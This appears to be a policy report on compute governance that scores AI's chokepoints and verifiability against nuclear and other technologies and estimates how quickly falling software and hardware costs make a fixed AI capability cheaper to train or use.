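# How falling compute costs change AI's chokepoints and verifiability over time

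## What chokepoint and verifiability scores measure

Compute governance is the attempt to control artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. Governments already do this by restricting exports of advanced chips, setting reporting duties for very large projects, and paying for data centres of their own. Supporters of compute governance often compare AI with nuclear technology. Building a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to produce and which inspectors can weigh and count. Similarly, building one of the world's most capable AI models requires thousands of specialised chips and a building with enough electricity to run them. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) cites a well-known proposal from Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, for an AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy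 Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants.

However, reaching any fixed level of AI ability takes less compute and money every year. If AI resembles nuclear technology because it needs scarce chips and large facilities, what happens to the resemblance as those needs shrink?

The nuclear comparison combines two claims that need separate answers. The first is that builders depend on something few suppliers can provide, so a government can cut them off. The second is that outsiders can tell whether a builder is keeping to the rules.

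### Why compute became the thing to govern

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Engineers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In training, a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its parameters (also called weights), the numbers that store what the model has learned. Inference is running the trained model, for instance to answer a question. A training run takes far more compute than any single answer, and one copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen chips to run. But so many people use these models that inference uses most AI compute overall.

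*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for governing compute that later writers mostly repeat. Developers combine data, algorithms and compute to produce a trained model. Data, algorithms and models are all information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once it is out. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that this, together with the way the industry makes chips, gives them four properties.

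A large project is detectable. When GovAI published *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a plain-language summary of a longer paper, leading clusters held tens of thousands of chips. One that Amazon had announced, with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Such sites can cover several football fields and need permits and a large power supply. The summary states that chips in these numbers "cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously". The full paper is more careful and allows that an owner might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding the building does not reveal which models are inside.

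Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and two users cannot have the same processing time at once.

Compute is also quantifiable, since officials can count chips and each type has a rated speed. US Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster exactly at the second limit, working at its full rated speed, would reach the first in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run below their rated speed and would take longer. A limit such as 10²⁶ is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. A new administration revoked the order in January 2025, but the European Union's AI Act also uses a compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI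 Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes that threshold, which is set at 10²⁵ FLOP.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives roughly the same figure. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes. Nvidia held more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. The supply of nuclear equipment looks less concentrated. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, keeps a control list of goods with both civilian and military uses, and between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each one.

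Sastry and colleagues compare compute to uranium in an appendix. Miners dig ore, which plants refine and then enrich to a lower or higher grade. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models of lower or higher ability. A chip corresponds most closely to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant, because chips do the processing and data is the material. One difference is that chips give off no radiation, so the detectors that find nuclear material at a border can't find them. A more serious difference is that someone who obtains a model's weights has the finished product and can skip training, while a bomb design still leaves its holder needing to enrich uranium.

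### Two scores and their indicators

The chokepoint score rates how much a technology depends on an input that few suppliers control and that users cannot easily replace. The verifiability score rates how reliably an outsider can detect that an actor is breaking a rule about the technology. Each score is high, medium or low. This scale was created for this report to compare technologies, and the literature has no agreed equivalent. It is coarse, and reasonable people could rate some technologies one level higher or lower.

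Three indicators make up the chokepoint score:

- the number of suppliers
- the availability of substitutes
- the share of projects that must use the input

An input gets a high chokepoint score only if it has at most a handful of suppliers, every substitute carries a heavy penalty, and almost no projects can do without it. The weakest of these indicators counts most, because a builder needs only one way around a restriction. For example, a monopoly on a component gives a government little power if buyers can do the same work with something else. The score is medium if a way around exists but is slow or expensive.

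The third indicator depends on what counts as a project, so the score has to specify which kind of AI it covers. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, object that compute controls cover only the high end, while dangerous systems built for one task run on hardware that anyone can buy. Their example is the Ukrainian military, which uses models with a few million parameters on small Nvidia modules roughly 14 times less powerful than the company's H200 data-centre chip. This is a good objection to a chokepoint score for "AI" as a whole, but a much weaker one to a score for training general-purpose models at the frontier (the most capable at a given date), since those do need the scarce chips. Sastry and colleagues concede the point about small specialised systems and limit their case accordingly.

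Verifiability has three indicators of its own:

- the size and visibility of the facilities
- the number of sites to inspect
- the ability to tell permitted from forbidden use

A high score means that violations need large installations, there are few enough of these to watch, and an inspector can recognise a violation in person or from satellite images. A low score means that a violation can take place in an ordinary room or on an ordinary computer and looks like everyday work.

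The verifiability score depends on the rule as well as the technology. Inspectors can check a treaty that caps the number of chips in a country by counting them, but checking a treaty that forbids training a model for weapons design requires knowing what the chips are computing, which is far harder. Ansari notes that electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that nobody has published error rates for detecting training runs this way. Automatic classifiers that also use network traffic and chip activity have reached 95 percent accuracy with cooperative data-centre operators, but their accuracy against an operator trying to disguise the work is unknown.

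A verifiability score can describe how much doubt remains, but no instrument settles how much doubt is acceptable. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and the treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

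### How the scores come apart

An input can be scarce and still easy to hide, as trained frontier models are. The nuclear comparison probably treats scarcity and visibility as one thing because they often go together. When Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs to AI training and the resulting model, they gave compute "high" on all four properties. They rated the trained model "high" for concentrated supply, because few organisations can produce one, and "low" for detectability, because it is a file that a thief can carry away and run on a modest number of machines.

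A technology can also lack chokepoints even though limits on it are easy to verify. Between the world wars, every major naval power could build its own battleships, and no outside supplier could have stopped them. Yet the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships without providing for inspections. Heavy armour and large guns were easy to distinguish from a merchant ship's fittings, and intelligence services could watch the shipyards.

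The difference matters in practice because policies depend on different scores. An export ban requires a chokepoint, but it can do some good even when nobody knows what the buyer would have done with the chips. Arms-control agreements depend on verifiability instead, so they can work between parties who each make everything at home. If chips became plentiful but large training runs still required conspicuous buildings, export bans would lose their effectiveness, while a treaty on declaring such runs might still work. If developers learned to spread a run over many small sites, the treaty would be hard to verify even if TSMC and ASML still fully controlled supply.

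### The usual snapshot

Comparisons of AI with older technologies mostly describe them as they stand at one moment. On the two scores, the usual picture looks like this:

| Object | Chokepoint | Verifiability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear material | High | High |
| Biotechnology | Low to medium | Low to medium |
| Software | Low | Low |
| Frontier AI training | Medium to high | Medium to high |

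Nuclear material has a high chokepoint score because every nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Judged on the third indicator alone, nuclear technology would score low on verifiability, because a plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also enrich it for weapons. Inspections compensate for this. States allow them partly because a nuclear programme is separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so a visit reveals little else. Vermeer counts only ten states that have ever built nuclear weapons, although dozens have the ability to make or acquire them.

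Biotechnology equipment is widespread, and much of it has ordinary uses. In Daley's example, the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing international system of verification. The scores stay above the minimum because the work involves physical things such as cell cultures, which laboratories handle under regulation.

Software scores low on both measures because copying it costs nothing and leaves no trace for an inspector to find. Vermeer's example is encryption. For about two decades, the United States treated strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. Determined users abroad got them anyway, American companies lost sales to foreign competitors, and the government lifted most of the controls within a few years of a critical 1996 National Academies report.

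Frontier AI training scores fairly high. The supply chain is narrow and general-purpose frontier models need its products, though weaker chips and older manufacturing methods can serve as less efficient substitutes. The clusters are large and few, but one that may be breaking a rule can look just like one doing permitted research or serving customers. Daley therefore places frontier compute somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to see and recognise, and biotechnology.

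Some scholars would give a lower verifiability score. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, sort technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Integration matters because inspecting a widely used technology exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. They expect arms control to fail where uses are hard to distinguish and integration is high, and in a brief illustrative coding they put semiconductors and high-performance computers in that group. This is a fair warning about the third indicator of verifiability. But the coding covers chips and computers in general, most of which are in phones, cars and offices, and it does not consider clusters of tens of thousands of AI chips, which outsiders can at least find. A score of medium to high seems defensible for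 a rule about the number and location of such chips, but it is probably too high for a rule about what they compute.

### From a snapshot to scores with dates

The table above is a snapshot comparison, which gives each technology one score at a single date. A time-indexed comparison gives every score a date and a rate of change. Even careful snapshots tend to hide the need for these. Vermeer's own table rates nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering on four characteristics. Only one of its sixteen entries describes a change, rating the barriers to competing in Internet development as "decreasing over time". The columns also do not all describe the same moment, since the treatment of biotechnology, according to a footnote, reflects policy at the time of the Asilomar Conference, a meeting of geneticists in 1975.

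Either score can rise or fall, and one can change while the other doesn't. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, largely because Soviet space launchers and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and negotiators could drop the demand for inspections. Violations had become easier to recognise, although the availability of rocket materials hadn't changed.

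For AI, a date on a score is useful only if it is clear whether the score covers the frontier or a fixed capability. A fixed capability is a set level of ability, such as a certain benchmark result or a certain dangerous skill, while the frontier moves over time. Developers can keep building larger clusters, so the scores for frontier training may stay where they are for many years, while the scores for reproducing a 2023 frontier model fall. Two people can disagree about whether AI is "still like nuclear technology" and both be right if one means the frontier and the other means a fixed capability.

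How long a training run stays detectable depends on both its size today and how fast the compute it needs falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous skill now takes a training run 100 times larger than the smallest run inspectors can reliably detect. If the compute needed halves every year, the run drops below that limit in between six and seven years. If it falls tenfold every year, the run does so in two. A score based only on today's compute would be the same in both cases. In general, a run that starts *M* times above the limit and shrinks by a factor of *r* each year reaches the limit in log *M* ÷ log *r* years.

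Inspectors may also improve, which would lower the limit and lengthen that time, but how much they will improve is very uncertain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates of what it would take to build verification into AI hardware in a form that rival states could trust. The estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

Sastry and colleagues expect better hardware and software to weaken many compute controls, and they never presented the nuclear parallel as permanent. They suggest that such controls may affect when a capability spreads, and to whom, more than whether it spreads at all. Daley likewise defends monitoring training compute in the near term, but not as "a permanent proxy" for what a model can do. On this view, controls on chips delay the spread of a capability, and the length of the delay depends mainly on how quickly the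 compute needed for training falls.

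## How fast training a given capability gets cheaper

Training a given capability gets cheaper because software progress (better algorithms and data) reduces the compute required, and better hardware reduces the cost of each unit of compute.

### The cost formula

Call the yearly gain from software *s* and the yearly gain in FLOP per dollar *h*. Then

cost after *t* years = initial cost ÷ (*s* × *h*)^*t*

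Suppose a training run costs $100 million today, a price chosen for illustration. If software makes training *s* = 3 times as efficient each year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, the cost falls by a factor of 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year. After three years it has fallen by a factor of 4.2³, or about 74, to roughly $1.35 million. If *s* is 10 instead, the yearly factor is 14, and the run costs about $36,000 after three years. Both values of *s* have serious defenders. After three years, a small company could afford the run if *s* is 3, and a well-off individual could if *s* is 10.

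The formula covers only the final training run, not the experiments and failed attempts through which a developer learns how to do it. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the AI company Magic, reports that the company's own first large runs "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways". The formula also leaves out the price of running the model afterwards, and it treats *s* and *h* as constants that apply to every capability, which is a rough approximation for *h* and a worse one for *s*.

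### Catching up and pushing the frontier

Catch-up progress, one of two quantities that people call "algorithmic progress", is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. If one laboratory first reaches a benchmark score with 10²⁵ FLOP, and another reaches it a year later with 10²⁴, catch-up progress was tenfold. Anyone with release dates, scores and compute estimates can measure it.

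Progress at the frontier is how much further the best developers get because their software has improved. Researchers usually express it as effective compute, which is the training compute a developer uses multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference year. A developer who uses 10²⁶ FLOP with software ten times as efficient as in the reference year has 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. Progress at the frontier is much harder to measure, because researchers need to know what the old methods would have achieved with today's compute, and nobody trains models at that scale with old methods. Researchers instead train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

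Catch-up may well be faster than progress at the frontier. A follower knows that the goal is reachable, may have read how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs, a practice called distillation. The *s* in the cost formula is the catch-up rate, because a fixed capability that worries governments is usually one that somebody already has. Many published figures describe progress at the frontier, or a mixture of the two.

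### The estimate of three times a year

Most discussions start from a figure of about 3× a year. For *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models published between 2012 and 2023, about 231 of which had enough information to use. They measured performance by the models' loss on three standard collections of text.

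Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, averaged over every token (which may be part of a word) in the text.

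Ho and colleagues began with a known scaling law, which relates the loss *L* to the number of parameters *N* and the amount of training data *D*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. They added time to the formula by assuming that each year of better algorithms has the same effect as multiplying *N* and *D* by fixed amounts, then found the amounts that best fit the record. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so adding the two growth rates gives a growth rate for compute.

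The paper compares about 90 versions of this model. In its preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 6.1 months. Its headline estimate, which takes the other versions into account, is a halving about every 8 months, with a 90 percent interval from 2 to 22 months. A halving every 8 months is a gain of 2^(12/8), or 2.8×, a year, and the interval corresponds to gains from 1.5× to 64× a year. The familiar "3×" is therefore much less certain than it sounds when quoted without the interval.

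*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the 8-month halving with two similar estimates. One is a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The other is about 3× a year, calculated from the prices of open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's figure is an insider's guess and the price-based one concerns the cost of using models, which may not change at the same rate as the cost of training them.

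Another problem is that the statistical method assumes all laboratories have equally good software at any given date. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Ho calls this assumption clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill had pointed out that it can bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. Ho describes this criticism as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

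The figure also stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Since then, developers have gained a great deal from post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. These include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Because the figure omits these gains, it is probably too low for recent models.

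### Trend lines through recent models

A simpler method avoids most of the statistics. It takes a fixed level of capability, plots each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and uses the slope of a line through those points as the rate of catch-up.

In an early use of this approach, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained well-known image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7× a year. A statistical model of the same field, computer vision, gave a faster rate, with the compute needed halving every nine months, or falling 2.5× a year. The two methods can therefore give different estimates even for a period when the models were simple and public.

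For language models from 2023 to 2025, the trend lines are far steeper. One calculation combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks at the time, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For every fifth point on the index, it drew a separate line showing how the compute needed to reach that score fell over time. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the slopes (on a logarithmic scale) came to 57-fold. At these rates, the compute needed to reach a given score halved every two to three months.

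The individual lines, however, are unreliable. The line for a score of 50 fell only twofold a year, but it rests on two models released within two months of each other. The line for a score of 45 fell almost 30,000-fold, which is not credible and pulls the average well above the median. The accompanying forecast was therefore a 20× decline over the following year, with a wide 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

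One of several objections from critics was that the results depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, large models whose developers reportedly made up for less efficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. Overtaking an inefficient leader is easy, so it is weak evidence of how fast anyone could overtake an efficient one. This mattered less than it first seemed, since removing the two models lowered the average from 57× to 44× and left the median at 16×. The results also leave out OpenAI's o1, which probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and perhaps with less compute, because no estimate of its compute is reliable enough to use.

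The objections about benchmarks are stronger. Developers of later models have had more time to tune them to popular tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. Both effects make a cheap recent model look more capable than it is, so the true rate of catch-up is probably lower than the trend lines show.

Reasoning models complicate the estimate in another way, because they write out long chains of working before they answer. This raises their scores but makes each answer more expensive, so some of the apparent saving in training is a cost that has moved to inference. An estimate of the total cost of using a capability should correct for this, but an estimate used to look for large training runs should not, because the runs really have become smaller.

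The two sides' positions ended up close. Critics accepted that 3× a year was too low an estimate for catch-up. In September 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The sceptical forecast was that a year later some model would match its score with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a fall of about 13×. The 80 percent range was 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, or falls of 4× to 63×.

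Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives a similar best guess of about 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. The published pretraining estimates he reviews range from about 1.1× to 300× a year. As a check, he compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and the much later gpt-oss-20b. The newer model does better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by a large margin that implies gains of 2× to 5× a year.

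Much of the gap between 3× and 60× arises because the methods measure different things. The statistical estimate is an average over the whole field, covers only pretraining, and ends in 2023. The trend lines track only record-setting models, include every source of improvement, such as distillation, and cover the years when post-training took off. They measure the right quantity, the cost of a fixed capability, but do so poorly because each rests on a handful of models. Around 10× seems the most sensible value for planning, though 3× remains quite possible.

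Single developers can also make large jumps. In September 2026 Magic reported matching the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a model that has been pretrained but not post-trained, with about 50 times less compute. The gain ranged from 21× on mathematics papers to 127× on worked solutions to maths problems. Magic attributes the gain to tens of separate changes in model design, training method and data. The result compares two recipes, so it isn't a yearly rate. The run used roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the compute of GPT-3. That is within the sceptical forecast for matching DeepSeek's earlier model, but the forecast concerned finished models on benchmarks, while Magic compared base models on loss.

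### Gains that grow with scale

Both methods usually treat a software improvement as a multiplier that is the same for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training an older design, the LSTM, and a newer one, the Transformer, at a range of sizes. An LSTM is a network that reads text in order and carries a memory forward. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, can compare all the words in a passage directly and underlies almost every current language model.

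The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Epoch AI, citing an earlier version of the paper, reports an advantage of 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The revised version makes the comparison at two levels of loss that correspond to nearly the same amounts of compute, and the advantages are 7.9× and 29×.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale because its loss falls faster as training compute *C* increases. Each design's loss, minus the irreducible part, falls as a power of *C*, with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067), or about *C*^1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's therefore grows as *C*^0.39, which is a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in *C*.

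Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave small gains that stayed the same at every size. The gains also overlapped, so a model with all the separately measured improvements gained only 7.9× over the LSTM, compared with the 21.7× predicted by multiplying them. One other change, correcting the balance between model size and training data, helps more in larger runs. In 2022 researchers found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they used, and that the two should grow together.

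Real training runs are much larger than these experiments. The biggest Transformer in the scaling tests had 29 million parameters, and according to Epoch AI the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, which is more than 100,000 times the compute of any of the LSTM runs. At that scale, they estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360× over the LSTM, or about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. The move to Transformers and the rebalancing of data and model size account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

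The total depends heavily on the difference between the two exponents. If that difference were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be 485× or 35,860×. LSTMs may also have suffered from less careful tuning, since few people have tried to scale them well. The direction of the effect is more certain, because it appears within the measured range and earlier work on speech models found the same thing. Ho and colleagues had also warned about it, noting that versions of their model in which the slopes changed over time fitted the historical data almost as well as the one they chose.

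A change of this kind, such as the Transformer, lowers the cost of training a fixed capability only once, by an amount that depends on how much compute that capability takes. Efficiency at the frontier seemed to keep rising because developers kept moving to larger training runs, where the gap between old and new designs is wider.

Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which only part of the network processes each word. Their efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant 2× when measured against ordinary Transformers. Figures with an old baseline can therefore overstate how fast a present-day capability is getting cheaper. They also overstate the gains at small scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total improvement over the period was perhaps 20×, so developers with small budgets have benefited much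 less from new algorithms than those with large ones.

However, this can't explain why the trend lines for 2023 to 2025 fall so steeply, because those lines hold capability fixed and nearly all the models on them are Transformers.

### Better data

Epoch AI's essay gives a simple reason to suspect that better data is behind the efficiency gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If training became 10× more efficient each year, it should have become about a million times more efficient in between, yet the two models are not so different in design. Their training data changed more. Early models learned from lightly filtered web pages, while later ones learned from heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks developers cared about.

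Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of better model-building recipes from that of better training text. They chose representative public recipes from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and representative public collections of training text from the same years. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because loss isn't a fair measure for models trained on different text.

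At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over six years, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two improvements were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. A developer could therefore benefit from the new data without adopting the new design. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44×, or 1.9× a year.

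The balance may be different for large models. Small models benefit a lot from carefully selected training data because they have little capacity. Large models can learn from mediocre text along with the good, and filtering too strictly forces developers to repeat the same material, which hurts performance. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another, although the best new one reportedly achieved a tenfold gain. Patel and Han also think efficiency is the wrong test of model design. Much of the research on model design aimed to let very large training runs finish without breaking down, a benefit that small experiments don't measure.

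A gain of 1.9× a year is still far below 10×. The experiment used only published methods and only pretraining, so the difference has to come from unpublished techniques, distillation, post-training, or tuning to benchmarks. Post-training can account for much of it. Gundlach and colleagues quote an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But a field can make that switch only once. If much of the fast catch-up from 2023 to 2025 came from it, *s* could fall again unless another gain of similar size follows.

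### The acceleration of 2026

New data in November 2026 suggested that progress in pretraining, at least, had sped up. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Since loss is an average of logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 17 percent a year after it.

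Multiplying *s* by seven would be a mistake. The chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would, with good reason, have preferred training FLOP. If OpenAI began using much more compute for pretraining, loss would fall faster even with no improvement in software. The series also follows the frontier, so it doesn't show what it costs someone else to match an older model.

The rival explanation is that several years of improvements arrived at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. The trend bends at almost exactly that time. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research that had piled up, and then did a few larger training runs on computers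 it already had. gw offers this as the explanation that others should have to beat, without insisting that it is true.

A fall of 0.022 a year for a little over three years comes to about 0.07, and nine months at 0.156 a year adds about 0.12. Averaged over the four years, the fall is roughly 0.05 a year. If the delay explains the bend, that average is the underlying pace, about twice the earlier trend and a third of the later one.

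Other evidence fits the delay story fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. He also cautions that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens partway through the series. He thinks the shape of the curve is unlikely to be an artefact of these problems, but does not rule it out.

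Broader measures of capability don't show the same bend. METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises. They suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output, so a better base model doesn't necessarily improve the finished product by the same amount.

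Loss is only a partial measure of capability. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

The bend is thus weak evidence that *s* has already risen, but there are better reasons to think it might rise in the future. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects that a burst of discoveries in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI systems contributing to them. Patel and Han report a similar argument about training data by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who says that finding better text largely means trying many variations and measuring the results, and that automated researchers could do this well. If *s* does rise, rates measured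 on the years up to 2025 will be too low for later years.

### Hardware prices

The other term in the formula, *h*, moves more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues measure hardware progress by Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They put the gain at 32× in ten years, or about 1.4× a year. Even the cautious estimates of software progress are mostly higher.

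But a developer pays the market price of computing time, which depends on scarcity as well as engineering. If demand for chips exceeds supply, or a component such as memory runs short, rental prices can rise even as chips improve. *h* then drops below 1, meaning each dollar buys less compute than the year before. For example, if the price of a given amount of compute rose about 40 percent in a year, *h* would be roughly 0.7 for that year.

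Magic's run of roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP cost about $0.5 million on Nvidia's GB200 systems, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in September 2026. One price isn't enough to tell whether *h* was above or below 1 that year, but Magic's figures do show how far software can outweigh hardware. At 1.4× a year, falling chip costs would take more than eleven years to match the fiftyfold saving that Magic reported from its recipe.

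The table below uses the cost formula to estimate how many years it will take for a training run that costs $100 million today to cost $1 million. The first column assumes that compute gets more expensive every year, and the middle column assumes that its price stays the same.

| Software gain per year (*s*) | *h* = 0.7 | *h* = 1 | *h* = 1.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 13.7 years | 6.6 years | 4.5 years |
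| 3× | 6.2 years | 4.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 10× | 2.4 years | 2.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 20× | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 50× | 1.3 years | 1.2 years | 1.1 years |

The price of chips matters a great deal if software progress is slow. If software improves 2× a year, a lasting chip shortage would make the wait about three times as long as it would be with steady hardware improvement. At 10× a year, the same shortage would add only about eight months. The cost would stop falling only if *h* dropped to 1/*s*, which at *s* = 10 would mean the price of compute rising tenfold every year.

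## Getting a capability from a model that already exists

Those waiting times apply to training a model from scratch. Once a developer has trained a model with a given capability, other people can pay to use it, run a copy of its weights, or train a cheaper model on its outputs. These routes are usually much quicker than waiting for a full training run to become affordable. Each still depends on something that somebody can withhold, though often not chips.

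### Paying to use a model

The simplest route is to use a model that a company runs for its customers, who then need no AI chips of their own. Many individuals use free versions, but heavier use costs money. Businesses usually connect through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model, and they typically pay by the token.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured how fast the price of getting a capability from an existing model is falling. They took five benchmarks in mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess, and worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years. The price of a given score fell by about 47 percent a quarter, which compounds to a factor of about 13 a year (1 ÷ 0.53⁴). It fell by a factor of 16 to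 19 a year for mathematics and 7 to 10 for games.

Their main example is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall in cost. At the average rate of 13× a year, the cost would have fallen only 47-fold in 18 months.

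Prices fall fastest when a capability is new. Roodman and Bye found that prices initially fell 66 percent a quarter (75× a year), but two years later were falling 32 percent a quarter (4.7× a year). If the decline slows steadily between those two rates, a task that costs $1,000 when a model can first do it costs about $27 a year later and about $3 after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to offer a capability can briefly charge a premium before competition removes it.

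Other estimates vary with the capability and period they cover. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the fall at 5× to 10× a year. An earlier Epoch AI study found falls of 9× to 900× a year depending on the score, with the fastest all in the most recent year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls might not last, and the slowdown that Roodman and Bye found suggests the warning was right.

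None of these figures shows how fast the compute behind an answer is falling. The price of an answer is

price = *F* × *c* × *m*

where *F* is the FLOP the model uses, *c* is what each FLOP costs the provider, and *m* is the ratio of the price to that cost. Suppose that in one year better software cuts *F* by a factor of 3, cheaper hardware cuts *c* by 1.4, and competition cuts *m* by 3.1. The price falls 13-fold, although the compute per answer has fallen only threefold. The split is invented, but it is consistent with the earlier estimate of about 3× a year from the prices of open models.

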